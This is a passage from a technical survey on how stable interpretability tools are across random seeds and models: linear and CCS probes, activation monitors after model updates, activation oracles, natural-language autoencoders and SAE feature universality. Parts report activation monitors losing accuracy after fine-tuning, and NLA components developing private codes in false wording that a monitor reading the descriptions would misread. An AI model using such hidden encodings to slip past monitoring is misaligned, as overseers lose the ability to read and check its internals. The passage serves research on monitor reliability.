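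Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations have published replications and extensions of attribution-graph work on Neuronpedia. But as of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test that retrains the transcoders behind a well-known graph with new seeds and traces the same prompts again. Such a test should compare the graphs' predictions as well as their nodes. A researcher can use each graph to predict how the model's answer will change if a group of latents is suppressed, then check that prediction on the original model. If graphs from several seeds contain different latents but correctly predict the same changes in the answer, the finding doesn't depend on any one dictionary.

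## Probes and language-model decoders that read activations

A linear probe avoids most of the ties between equally good solutions and the local optima that make dictionaries differ between runs, because it learns one direction instead of thousands, its labels define what it should detect, and its loss is convex. The trained direction can still contain part of the random initialization. Decoders that describe activations in words retain much more from their starting point, because they start as copies of a language model and already contain everything that model learned from its training text.

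### A penalty gives the probe one optimum

With the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ added, a probe's loss has a single minimum. The penalty curves upward in every direction, so if two different weight vectors tied for the lowest loss, the vector halfway between them would have a lower loss still, which is impossible. The seed then matters only if training stops before reaching the minimum. (Training on small random batches with a fixed step size also leaves some jitter around it.)

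It is easy to stop training too soon. With step size $\eta$, each step leaves a fraction $1-\eta\lambda$ of any part of the weights that the data don't affect. If $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, 99% of that part remains after 1,000 steps, and shrinking it to 1% takes about 460,000 steps. Raising $\eta$ to 0.1 cuts this to about 4,600 steps.

### What survives of a random start

Without a penalty, part of the start never disappears. The gradient of the loss on one example is $(p-y)\,x$, a multiple of that example's activation. Every step of gradient descent therefore adds some combination of the $n$ training activations to the weights, and after any number of steps

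$$w = w_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i x_i .$$

The starting weights are a sum $w_0 = w_\parallel + w_\perp$, where $w_\parallel$ is a combination of the training activations and $w_\perp$ is perpendicular to all of them. Training can change only $w_\parallel$. With 500 examples, the activations span at most 500 of 4,096 dimensions. A random start spreads its squared length evenly over all the dimensions on average, so training leaves about $3{,}596/4{,}096$, or 88%, of that squared length unchanged.

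The same holds for any loss that depends on the weights only through $w \cdot x$, and for gradient descent with momentum. It doesn't hold exactly for Adam, an optimizer that rescales each coordinate separately, because the rescaled steps can leave the span of the data. With Adam, $w_\perp$ changes, but the change doesn't improve the fit to the training examples.

The surviving part has no effect on the training examples, since $w_\perp \cdot x_i = 0$, and little effect on new activations that resemble them. It matters on shifted data, where activations can have large components outside the training span. Suppose the initial weight vector had length 1, so $w_\perp$ has length 0.94. If a new activation has a component of length 10 outside the span, $w_\perp$ typically changes the probe's score by about $0.94 \times 10/\sqrt{3{,}596}$, or 0.16. For a component of length 100, the change is about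 1.6, which could move a probability from 50% to 83% with one seed and to 17% with another.

$w_\perp$ also matters for steering, because a researcher who adds a probe's weight vector to a model's activations adds $w_\perp$ too. If two runs learn the same vector of length 2 within the span but keep unrelated $w_\perp$ components of squared length 0.88, their cosine similarity is $4/(4+0.88)$, or 0.82, and 18% of the squared length of each steering vector comes from the random start. Longer training reduces that share only slowly. With more dimensions than examples, a probe can almost always separate the training data perfectly, so the loss keeps falling as the weights grow, but the weights grow more and more slowly.

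Starting the weights at zero removes the problem because $w_\perp$ is then zero. A penalty also works if training runs long enough. Projecting a trained probe's weights onto the span of the training activations also removes the problem, without changing any training prediction.

Starting a probe's weights at zero doesn't make it reliable on data that differs from its training data. Barin-Pacela and colleagues show that when a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, a boundary that is straight in concept space can be curved in activation space. A linear probe that classifies its training data perfectly can then fail on new combinations of the same concepts.

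### Accuracy repeats better than direction

Probe accuracy usually varies little between repetitions on similar data. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained probes to recognize correct answers in 11 language models, using three seeds to vary the split between training and test data. The standard deviation of AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one, was below 0.02 in 10 of the 11 models. The standard deviation rose to about 0.20 when probes for two of the models were applied to other datasets. Those probes were trained with a regularization penalty, so different training samples are a likelier cause than the starting weights.

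Small test sets can make accuracy look less stable than it is. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) trained syntax probes on seven models with three seeds each, and the standard deviation of accuracy across seeds ranged from zero to 6.4 percentage points. The largest was for a Gemma model, whose three probes scored 60.4%, 47.9% and 62.5%. Every accuracy in the comparison is a multiple of 1/48, which suggests a test set of 48 examples, so the gap between the best and worst Gemma probes would be seven answers.

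Probe directions vary much more than probe accuracy. In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025), ten probes trained on different sets of 500 examples from the same data had an average cosine similarity of 0.25. The paper attributes this to the different samples. Different random starts could also produce low similarity, and training ten probes from different starts on one set of examples would show how much the starts contribute.

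*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) found the same gap in small networks that solve puzzles. Several of its maze probes reached 78% to 85% accuracy but pointed in different directions when the seed selected different puzzles. In another comparison, probes for the same property had a cosine similarity of about 0.71 across seeds, while probes for three different kinds of rule violation had a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with each other. The paper suggests that these three probes read a shared direction for broken rules, but some of their similarity could come from peculiarities of the puzzles they were all trained on. Comparing probes for different violations trained under different seeds would remove that influence.

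Probe directions are unstable partly because a probe's weights must cancel noise as well as detect the signal. Suppose one coordinate of the activation is $x_1 = s + n$ and another is $x_2 = n$, where $s$ is the signal and $n$ is noise. The averages of the two classes differ only along $(1, 0)$, but the best probe uses $(1, -1)$, because subtracting $x_2$ removes the noise. The cosine between these two directions is only 0.71. In thousands of dimensions, training has to estimate many such corrections from a limited sample, so they change with the examples.

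*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) measured this effect. It trained 150 probes, covering 25 tasks, three layers and two models, five times each, leaving out a different fifth of the questions each time. The median cosine similarity between the two least similar versions of each probe was 0.82 in one model and 0.84 in the other. For directions computed as the difference between class averages, the median was 0.99 in both models. Any two versions of a probe shared three quarters of their training questions, which helps explain why they were so much more similar to each other than the toxicity probes were.

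The difference between class averages needs no training, so it has no starting weights that could affect the result. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) moved probes from one language model to another and found that probes based on this difference did as well as or better than tuned logistic regression. The difference is therefore a sensible default for steering and a useful check on directions from trained probes.

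*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) tests whether a probe's direction is stable before interpreting it. Each probe has 64 training examples in 2,048 dimensions. The test resamples the 32 pairs of examples 200 times, retrains the probe each time, and counts a direction as stable if the average cosine between the retrained directions and the original exceeds 0.8. This works only if the starting weights are zero or differ between repetitions. Without a penalty on the weights, 97% of the squared length of a random start would survive training in these probes. If every repetition used the same random start, the directions would therefore look stable whatever the data contained.

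Cosine similarity also counts differences that can't affect a probe's output. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compare probes $w_A$ and $w_B$ with a version weighted by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}} .$$

The cosine similarity between two probes, when weighted by the covariance of the activations, equals the correlation between their scores on those activations. In one study, the activations effectively filled fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions, so most of the space barely affected any score. For truth probes trained on one kind of statement and tested on another, the weighted measure accounted for 98% of the variation in performance, against 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. Probes from two seeds can therefore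 have a low ordinary cosine similarity and still work as the same detector. For steering, ordinary cosine similarity remains the right measure, because steering adds the whole vector to the model's activations.

### When the model changes under the probe

Companies that use probes to monitor a deployed model often update the model and keep the old probe. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two models for four safety-related properties, such as whether a request is harmful. For each combination of model, property and layer, Duan trained five probes, each on a different 85% sample of the training data, then froze them and tested them on updated versions of the model. Duan counted an update as harmful to a probe if it lowered the probe's AUC by at least 0.05.

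Storing the model's weights at lower precision harmed probes in 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which adds small weight matrices to the model, harmed them in 43% of cases, and in 54% when the underlying model was also stored at low precision. The rate also depended on the property being probed, and was 57% for personal information and 8% for refusals.

Retraining the probes on the updated model's activations recovered most of the lost performance. Realigning the new activations with the old ones, which requires no labels, worked in all 111 cases that needed repair. The information had mostly stayed in the model, but its direction had moved. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) found that probes decayed faster in a model that was still training, falling to near chance within 1,500 steps. A linear map plus an offset, fitted to paired activations, restored them in all nine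 cases, while rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance.

A frozen probe's falling accuracy is poor evidence that a model has lost a property. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, track a frozen probe alongside one they refit at each checkpoint, and the two change differently during post-training. Each refit also brings new sampling noise, so researchers first need to know how much refits differ when the model stays the same, as they do with SAEs trained separately on each checkpoint.

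### Control tasks

A probe's high accuracy can come from what the probe learns rather than what the model represents. With 500 examples in 4,096 dimensions, a linear probe can fit even random labels perfectly, so its accuracy on the training examples is no evidence of what the model represents. Accuracy on held-out examples is better evidence, but a probe can still do well on them by memorizing.

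Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to measure how much a probe's accuracy depends on what the model represents rather than on the probe's ability to memorize. To test a probe for parts of speech, they created a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary an arbitrary tag. "Dog" might always get tag 7 and "run" tag 2. A probe can learn these tags and apply them to new occurrences of the same words, but only by memorizing, because the tags have no linguistic meaning. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. If a probe scores 95% on real tags and 90% on arbitrary ones, its 95% is weak evidence that the model represents parts of speech. They found that linear probes were generally more selective than probes with hidden layers, which have more capacity to memorize.

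A control task measures how much a kind of probe can learn by itself, while applying the same probe to a model with random weights tests how much the model's training contributed. Neither control tests whether retraining the probe from a different random initialization would produce the same direction, and even a highly selective probe can retain most of its random initialization.

### Probes with non-convex losses

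A probe with a hidden layer has a non-convex loss, and its hidden units can differ between seeds much as an SAE's latents do. A linear probe can also vary between seeds if its training objective isn't convex. The best-known example is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022 as a way to determine, without labels, whether a model represents a statement as true.

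CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, one answering yes and the other no. The probe gives them probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ of being true, and training minimizes the average of

$$(p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2 .$$

The first term requires the two probabilities to add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second rewards confidence, since a probe that always output 0.5 would satisfy the first term without distinguishing the statement from its negation.

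If weights $w$ give a pair the probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0.01. With no bias term, $-w$ gives 0.1 and 0.9, and the loss is the same. The midpoint between them, where all weights are zero, gives 0.5 and 0.5 and a loss of 0.25. The loss is therefore not convex, because a convex loss would be at most 0.01 at the midpoint. This particular tie is harmless, because a few labels are enough to determine which end of the direction means "true".

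CCS probes trained from different random starts can differ in more than sign, so users train several and keep the one with the lowest loss. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for detecting false statements by language models, trains CCS from ten starts and uses labels only to choose the sign.

Restarts help avoid poor optima, but they can't separate truth from other properties that achieve the same loss. Farquhar and colleagues (2023) pointed out that the loss has no term for truth. For any yes-or-no property of the question, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe can answer $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ if the property holds, and the reverse if it doesn't. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every pair. When they added distracting words to the texts, the probes often learned to detect those words. Their proof assumes that a probe can compute any function. A linear probe can use only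 properties that the model represents along a direction, but there may be many of those.

Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, have since measured how much the result depends on the start. They trained CCS probes with 30 seeds on each of nine datasets, using layer 16 of Llama 2 7B and a version of the loss that treats the two answers symmetrically. These are the mean accuracies and standard deviations for four of the datasets, with activations from the answer or from the full stop after it:

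| Dataset | Answer | Full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about cities | 99% ± 0 | 99% ± 0 |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 87% ± 0 | 87% ± 7 |
| EntailmentBank | 79% ± 10 | 82% ± 16 |
| SNLI (inference between sentences) | 71% ± 14 | 85% ± 6 |

Schouten and Bloem also removed each term of the loss in turn. On film reviews, accuracy fell from 87% to 60% without the confidence term, but only to 81% without the consistency term. A probe can easily satisfy the consistency term along any direction in which the activations hardly vary, because both probabilities then stay near 0.5. The confidence term pushes the probe towards directions with more variation, and in these datasets the difference between true and false is often one of them.

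They therefore measure consistency relative to how much the activations vary along a direction. Finding the best direction by this standard is an eigenvalue problem, which can be solved without a random start. This method was about as accurate as CCS. It also showed that where CCS varied between seeds, the data contained no single dominant difference between the paired texts. The seeds disagreed because the dataset was ambiguous, and keeping only the run with the lowest of ten losses would have hidden the disagreement.

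CCS is now mainly of historical interest as a way to extract what a model knows. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) compared it with a newer method that also needs no labels. CCS scored 67% on a set of mathematics problems and 63% on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, even with the best layer and sign chosen for it. The newer method scored 77% and 91%, respectively.

### Decoders that begin as a language model

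A probe answers one question that the researcher chose in advance. An activation oracle is a language model fine-tuned to take another model's activations as input and answer ordinary-language questions, such as "What is the speaker's goal?" It is usually a copy of the model under study with small trainable additions (*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, 2026). In *Activation Oracles* (2025), researchers trained each oracle on about a million examples, then used it on fine-tuned versions of the original model without training it further.

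Starting an oracle from a copy of a language model is an extreme form of warm start, because the copy brings facts, associations and habits of phrasing, whereas a dictionary copied from an earlier checkpoint brings a list of directions. If an oracle answers that an activation concerns Paris, that information may come from the activation, or the oracle may have detected "Eiffel Tower" and inferred Paris from what it already knew. The wording of the answer doesn't help distinguish these cases because, as *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) notes, the answers don't indicate how certain they are.

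Natural-language autoencoders (NLAs) use a reconstruction test instead of questions. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one language model, the verbalizer, to describe an activation in text, and another, the reconstructor, to rebuild the activation from the text alone. Both start as copies of the model under study. Reinforcement learning then rewards descriptions that let the reconstructor rebuild the activation accurately.

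The training objective doesn't favour true descriptions over false ones. If the verbalizer swapped "cat" and "dog" everywhere and the reconstructor swapped them back, reconstruction would be just as good. The initialization therefore has to steer training toward true descriptions. Starting both halves as plain copies of the language model worked badly and produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first fine-tuned them on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, and added a penalty to keep the descriptions readable. Fine-tuning brought explained variance to 0.3–0.4, and reinforcement learning raised it to 0.6–0.8. The descriptions kept the summaries' short paragraphs and bold headings through the end of training.

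### How much of the warm start survives

An Alignment Forum post from the summer of 2026, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested whether false content persists as well as style. The experimenters trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, changing only the texts that Claude wrote for the warm start. When Claude ended every text with a sentence saying that Carthage must be destroyed, reinforcement learning removed the sentence within 100 iterations. Descriptions could be at most 150 tokens long, so a fixed sentence took up space that could have helped reconstruction.

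In a second experiment, Claude wrote false statements about each passage. A separate Claude model then judged what share of the trained verbalizer's claims about 1,000 new passages were true:

| Warm start | Explained variance before and after reinforcement learning | True claims before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary texts | 0.61 → 0.70 | 21% → 7.6% |
| False texts | 0.33 → 0.68 | 0.08% → 0.7% |

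The two NLAs reconstructed activations almost equally well, but one made about ten times as many true claims as the other. Training removed parts of the warm start that took up space and kept falsehoods that didn't harm reconstruction. The false texts still carried some information, since they nearly always quoted the passage's last word correctly. An NLA trained only on final paragraphs, which describe that word, reached 0.67, so most of the reconstruction may depend on a small piece of true information that both warm starts supplied.

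These NLAs were small, and larger ones make more true claims. The post cites Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, where 64% of claims about a passage's theme and 24% of claims about its details were true, even though explained variance was lower, at 0.61.

Dingeto's audit of a published NLA for the same Qwen model supports the same conclusion. Changing one specific claim at a time to a false alternative made reconstruction worse for only about 2% of 1,517 claims, although the test isn't sensitive enough to detect every claim that matters. On artificial data with known contents, the verbalizer and reconstructor also developed private codes in all five standard training runs, with the verbalizer using false wording that the reconstructor had learned to decode. Depending on the code, reconstruction relied on that wording in 53% to 89% of cases. With a separately trained reconstructor, this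 fell to between 8% and 23%, while true claims remained useful.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden codes in their own NLAs, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affected reconstruction. But a paraphrase preserves the meaning of a false word, so a code in which "red" stands for "large" would pass that test. Testing the descriptions with an independent reconstructor is the better control, because that reconstructor shares no training history with the verbalizer.

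Studies that train decoders with several seeds mostly report average scores, and even a stable average doesn't show whether two seeds would describe the same activation in the same way. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), an extra training stage raised a score for capturing the gist of a text by 0.089, with a standard deviation of 0.010 over five seeds. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) used three seeds per training recipe. One of their tests, which checks whether descriptions reveal that a model has invented a fact, varied so much between seeds that they did not use it to compare recipes. They also found that longer training made descriptions less informative about mathematical reasoning and about a book's historical period, even as reconstruction kept improving.

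### Testing whose knowledge a description contains

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, designed a test to separate information in the activation from information already in the decoder. They first showed that a common benchmark can't separate the two. Its questions cover facts such as a country's currency, and Llama 3.1 8B averaged 64% when given only the text, the same as a decoder fine-tuned to read activations.

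They then taught the model under study facts about invented people, such as their country and favourite food, and asked decoders to read those facts from its activations. In one version, the facts fitted stereotypes associated with each name. In another, the experimenters shuffled the facts among the people, and in a third, both names and facts were made up. They tested a fine-tuned decoder and Patchscopes, a method that inserts an activation into an untrained copy of the model. Averaged over six kinds of fact, the accuracies were:

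| Facts | Who had learned them | Fine-tuned decoder | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the name | Model under study | 33% | 23% |
| Shuffled | Model under study | 4% | 12% |
| Made up | Model under study | 0% | 0% |
| Made up | Both | 24% | 35% |
| Made up | Decoder only | 27% | 37% |

The zeros alone would be weak evidence, since a decoder may be unable to produce answers it has never seen. But accuracy also collapsed on the shuffled facts, which used ordinary answers. When decoders read activations from the model that had learned the shuffled facts, their answers matched the original, stereotyped facts better than the shuffled ones.

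The last row is the clearest sign that the decoder uses its own knowledge, because the model under study had no information about these people and a faithful decoder should have scored zero. Some of that score may come from guessing, since the last two rows used at most ten possible answers for each kind of fact and Patchscopes is marked correct if any of its many outputs contains the right one. But guessing from a list that only the decoder has learned still uses the decoder's knowledge.

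A decoder can also answer correctly by recovering the input text and reasoning from it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) treats this as a major obstacle to evaluating oracles. Li and colleagues showed that this approach is feasible by training a separate model to reconstruct the text from the activations and giving the reconstructed text to a language model. The two-step method matched the fine-tuned decoder on most of the benchmark's tasks.

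Descriptions can still carry information from the activation. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge a writer's age group, a book's period or an essay writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, it did better with an NLA's descriptions of its activations than with the text itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues provide causal evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back to activations, and steered the model with the difference. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time.

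Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that claims are more often true when they recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. A single decoder can repeat the same false assumption across tokens, so a stricter check would compare decoders with different warm starts, ideally ones that use summaries from different language models. To check a specific fact, researchers can also give the decoder activations from a version of the model that never learned it. If the fact still appears in the decoder's output, that output isn't evidence that the original model learned it.

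## Features that recur in independently trained models

A latent that appears with every random seed used to train the interpretability tool could still be specific to one language model, so researchers also look for the same features in separately trained models. The universality hypothesis is that such models develop the same features and circuits. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) also calls this convergent learning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which the same core features and circuits arise in every network trained on similar tasks and data with similar techniques.

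The evidence favours a weaker form of universality. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) studied small networks that learned to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as two rotations. All the networks used versions of one algorithm, but even networks with the same architecture could build it from different sets of representations.

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) offer recurrence as evidence that latents are not merely artifacts of dictionary learning. Two models with different seeds start from unrelated weights, and so do the SAEs trained on them. If both SAEs learn a latent for Arabic script, something common to both runs must have produced it, and the obvious candidate is a feature that both models learned. Bricken and colleagues caution that the SAE's training process could also be the common cause if it produces the same artifacts every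 time.

### Comparing latents between models

Within one model, researchers can compare two latents by the cosine similarity of their directions. This usually fails between models, because their activations may differ in dimension, and even when the dimensions match, the axes may not correspond. A LessWrong post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, reports that transformers with the same architecture, trained on the same tasks from different seeds, have activation spaces that differ by what looks like a random rotation. Fine-tuned and pruned copies of a model are exceptions, because they largely keep the original's axes.

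Researchers therefore compare when latents fire. They run both models on the same text, record the strengths $f_i$ of each latent in the first dictionary and $g_j$ of each latent in the second, and take the best correlation for each latent:

$$\rho_i = \max_j \frac{\mathrm{cov}(f_i, g_j)}{\sigma(f_i)\,\sigma(g_j)} .$$

If two latents each fire on 1% of tokens, always with the same strength, their correlation is close to the share of those tokens they have in common. Because $\rho_i$ is a maximum over thousands of candidates, it is well above zero even for unrelated dictionaries, so it needs a baseline. To compare models with different tokenizers, *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) matched stretches of tokens that spell the same text, so that "1989" in one model lines up with "198" and "9" in another, and compared activations at the end of each stretch.

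Once latents are paired across models, researchers can also test whether the two sets of directions have the same arrangement. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* uses two scores. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all the latents in one model, does the same for their partners, and correlates the two lists. Rotating either space doesn't change these distances. SVCCA keeps the main directions of each set, finds the linear combinations that correlate best between the sets, and averages those correlations. It is more lenient than RSA because it ignores stretching as well as rotation.

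Between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, SVCCA was 0.70 and RSA was 0.195, compared with 0.009 and 0.0004 for random pairings. Smaller sets of latents score higher by chance, so they need their own baselines. In the Pythia models, 24 paired latents about emotions had an SVCCA of 0.83. Shuffling their partners reduced this to 0.15, still higher than the shuffled score of 0.05 for 228 latents about time.

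These scores cover only latents that had a convincing match in the other model. The experimenters dropped pairs that fired mainly on punctuation or shared no top token, which typically left about 20% of the pairs. The result shows that matched latents are arranged similarly in the two models, but not how many latents match.

### Latents recur more than neurons

Bricken and colleagues trained two one-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds, then trained an SAE with 4,096 latents on each. For latents in the first SAE, the median correlation with the closest match in the second was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for the transformers' own neurons. Neurons can be read without training a tool, so the large differences between them can come only from the models. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found that only 1% to 5% of neurons passed its threshold for universality across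 GPT-2 models trained from different seeds.

Latents recurred more than neurons even though the SAEs added randomness. This is good evidence that latents are closer to what the models have in common. The comparison somewhat favors latents, though, because each latent had 4,096 possible matches and each neuron had only 512.

Latents that fire together can affect the model's predictions differently. The two Arabic-script latents had a firing correlation of 0.91, but their effects on the scores of all possible next tokens had a correlation of 0.23. Much of the disagreement was over implausible tokens. When Bricken and colleagues counted only the effect on the token that came next, latents that fired together also tended to help predict the same tokens.

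### Separating the model's seed from the tool's

In that experiment, the second dictionary came from a new transformer and a new SAE run, so either could have caused the mismatches. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, separated the two. They trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on every layer of Pythia-160M and of Mamba-130M, a model that passes a running state from token to token instead of using attention. Both models learned from the same collection of text and use the same tokenizer. For each Pythia latent, the researchers found the best correlation with any latent at any layer of Mamba. They then repeated the search in a Pythia model trained from another seed, and in new SAEs on the original Pythia. These are the average best correlations:

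| Pythia latents compared with | ReLU SAEs with L1 | TopK SAEs | ReLU SAEs, 2.8B models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, new SAE seed | 0.806 | 0.726 | 0.878 |
| Another Pythia model | 0.725 | 0.680 | 0.847 |
| Mamba | 0.681 | 0.643 | 0.792 |

Random SAEs of matching size and sparsity almost never averaged above 0.196. The Mamba average is 0.319 below a perfect 1. Changing only the SAE seed produces a shortfall of 0.194, retraining the model adds about 0.08 to it, and changing the architecture adds about 0.04 more. The true effect of architecture may be a little larger, because Mamba has twice as many layers and therefore twice as many candidate partners.

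The depths at which latents matched are harder to attribute to the SAEs. Latents from layer $l$ of Pythia's 12 layers mostly matched latents near layer $2l$ of Mamba's 24. Wang and colleagues used the same SAE recipe at every layer, so nothing in the recipe makes matches more likely at corresponding depths.

### A crossed design

The cleanest way to separate the two seeds is to cross them. Call the models A and B, and train an SAE on each with seed 1 and another with seed 2. The percentages here are invented for illustration:

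| Comparison | What differs | Shared latents |
|---|---|---|
| A1 with A2, B1 with B2 | SAE seed | 55% |
| A1 with B2, A2 with B1 | Model and SAE seed | 40% |
| A1 with B1, A2 with B2 | Model | 40% |

It would be wrong to conclude that the models disagree about 60% of their features, because 45% of latents have no match even when the model is the same. The tool's own disagreement sets a ceiling of 55%. Suppose model B has one of A's features with probability $a$, and an SAE trained on B finds a feature that B has with probability $r$. Then

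$$r = 0.55, \qquad a\,r = 0.40, \qquad a = \frac{0.40}{0.55} \approx 0.73 .$$

On this estimate, the models share about 73% of the features behind A's latents. All the comparisons must use the same matching rule, and cosines are rarely meaningful between models, so the ceiling should also come from firing correlations. The last row of the table checks for an effect of shared starting weights. If its value were well above the middle row's, the common SAE seed would be creating some of the agreement.

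### How the ceiling calculation can fail

The calculation assumes that whether B has a feature is independent of how easily an SAE finds it. If each latent $i$ has its own $a_i$ and $r_i$, the ratio actually equals

$$\frac{\sum_i a_i r_i}{\sum_i r_i},$$

which gives most weight to the latents that SAEs find reliably. Suppose half of A's latents always reappear with a new SAE seed and the other half reappear 10% of the time, for an average of 55%. If B has 78% of the features in the stable half and 20% of those in the unstable half, the two models' SAEs share 40% of latents, but the models agree on only 49% of the features. If B has 70% of the stable half and all of the unstable half, the SAEs again share 40%, but the models agree on 85%. The ratio is 73% in both cases.

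Real latents are likely to violate the assumption. In GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues found that some latents nearly always reappear and others almost never do. Wang and colleagues had a language model rate how complex each latent's meaning was, and found that simpler latents matched better between models. The trend was weaker between SAEs trained on the same model with different seeds, so complexity seems to affect agreement between models more than agreement between SAE seeds. The best matches, with correlations near 1, were mostly latents for single tokens.

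Loose matching also inflates the ratio. If a share $f$ of the latents without a real counterpart pass the test anyway, the corrected ratio is $(0.40-f)/(0.55-f)$, which is 67% when $f$ is 10% and 50% when $f$ is 25%.

### Ceilings in published studies

Wang and colleagues come closest to the crossed design. Dividing their averages gives 0.90 for two Pythia models and 0.84 for Pythia and Mamba. These ratios suggest that the tool causes much of the apparent disagreement, but they are not shares of features, because average correlations don't multiply the way probabilities do.

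Ognev and colleagues found a much larger gap. They trained TopK SAEs on four models from different developers, each with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. The median best correlation between models was 0.45, compared with 0.77 between two SAEs trained with different seeds on one of the models, a ratio of 0.58. A lower ratio is unsurprising because the models had different training data and the study compared one layer per model instead of searching every layer. The 0.77 ceiling comes from a single pair of seeds.

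The similarity between two seeds on the same model is a poor ceiling for comparisons between models if its SAEs had less training than the ones in the main comparison. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* reports a score of 0.376 between two seeds on Pythia-70M, well below the 0.70 between two Gemma models, but the SAEs behind the lower score had trained on about 1% as many tokens as the public Pythia SAEs in the main experiments. On a one-layer model trained on children's stories, two seeds scored 0.94. Li found that, with a strict cosine threshold of 0.9, the overlap between seeds on one layer of Pythia-70M rose throughout training and reached 20% after 200 million activations. When the SAEs instead trained repeatedly on a sample of 12,288 activations, almost no features matched.

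*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) removed some of a language model's weights and compared SAEs for the full and pruned versions. After light pruning, 50% to 80% of latents matched between the versions. Only 1.1% to 3.9% matched between SAE seeds on the same model, the supposed ceiling for agreement between models. The paper treats the gap as proof that its results reflect pruning and not seed noise. But a pruned model can't resemble the original more closely than the original resembles itself, so something else must have raised the agreement. The most likely cause is shared starting weights, as with Gemma Scope, because the paper uses seed 0 as the reference for comparisons between versions. Training the pruned model's SAE from another seed would test this.

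In their discussion of universality, Bricken and colleagues give no figure for SAEs trained on the same model, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 0.72 and 1 came from their SAEs rather than from differences between the models.

### One dictionary for several models

Fitting a single dictionary to all the models also avoids disagreement between separately trained dictionaries. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) did this for three image models. At each training step, one randomly chosen model's encoder sets the latent strengths, and each model's decoder uses them to reconstruct that model's activations. Depending on the model, 23% to 38% of the joint latents had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with their match in an SAE trained on that model alone. Ordinary SAEs trained on DINOv2, one of the three models, also differ a good deal between seeds, so joint training may not explain the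 whole difference.

Ognev and colleagues fitted 32,768 shared latents to their four language models, giving each model its own encoder and decoder. Half of the time, training selects the 128 active latents using all four models together, and the other half it uses one random model. The loss also depends on how well each model's latent strengths reconstruct the other models' activations. After training, when the latents were selected from each model alone, the median correlation between models was 0.79. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for separate SAEs.

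The 0.79 across four models is slightly higher than the 0.77 for two SAE seeds on one model, but this can't mean that features match better across models than within one. Joint training eliminates the difference between SAE seeds, but it also directly rewards agreement. In an earlier version of the experiment, removing the reward for reconstructing other models lowered the median correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. Some pressure to agree remained even then, because the models still shared their choice of active latents during training. Shuffling latents among others with similar firing rates gave correlations near zero, which rules out chance as an explanation for the agreement but doesn't rule out the pressure from joint training.

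The joint dictionary is still informative. On new text, each encoder receives only its own model's activations, so all four models must contain the information used to compute the shared latents. But the dictionary, like a probe, may read information that the model doesn't use as a unit. The average correlation between models was 0.52 for scores of how well latents track their inputs and 0.48 for scores of how well they influence the output. Ognev and colleagues call this functional agreement partial.

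Crosscoders have a similar bias. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) notes that their joint loss favours shared latents, since one shared latent can reduce the error in both models. Some versions, including the one in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026), also designate some latents as shared in advance, so those latents are not evidence of universality.

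### Recurrence from shared text or a shared recipe

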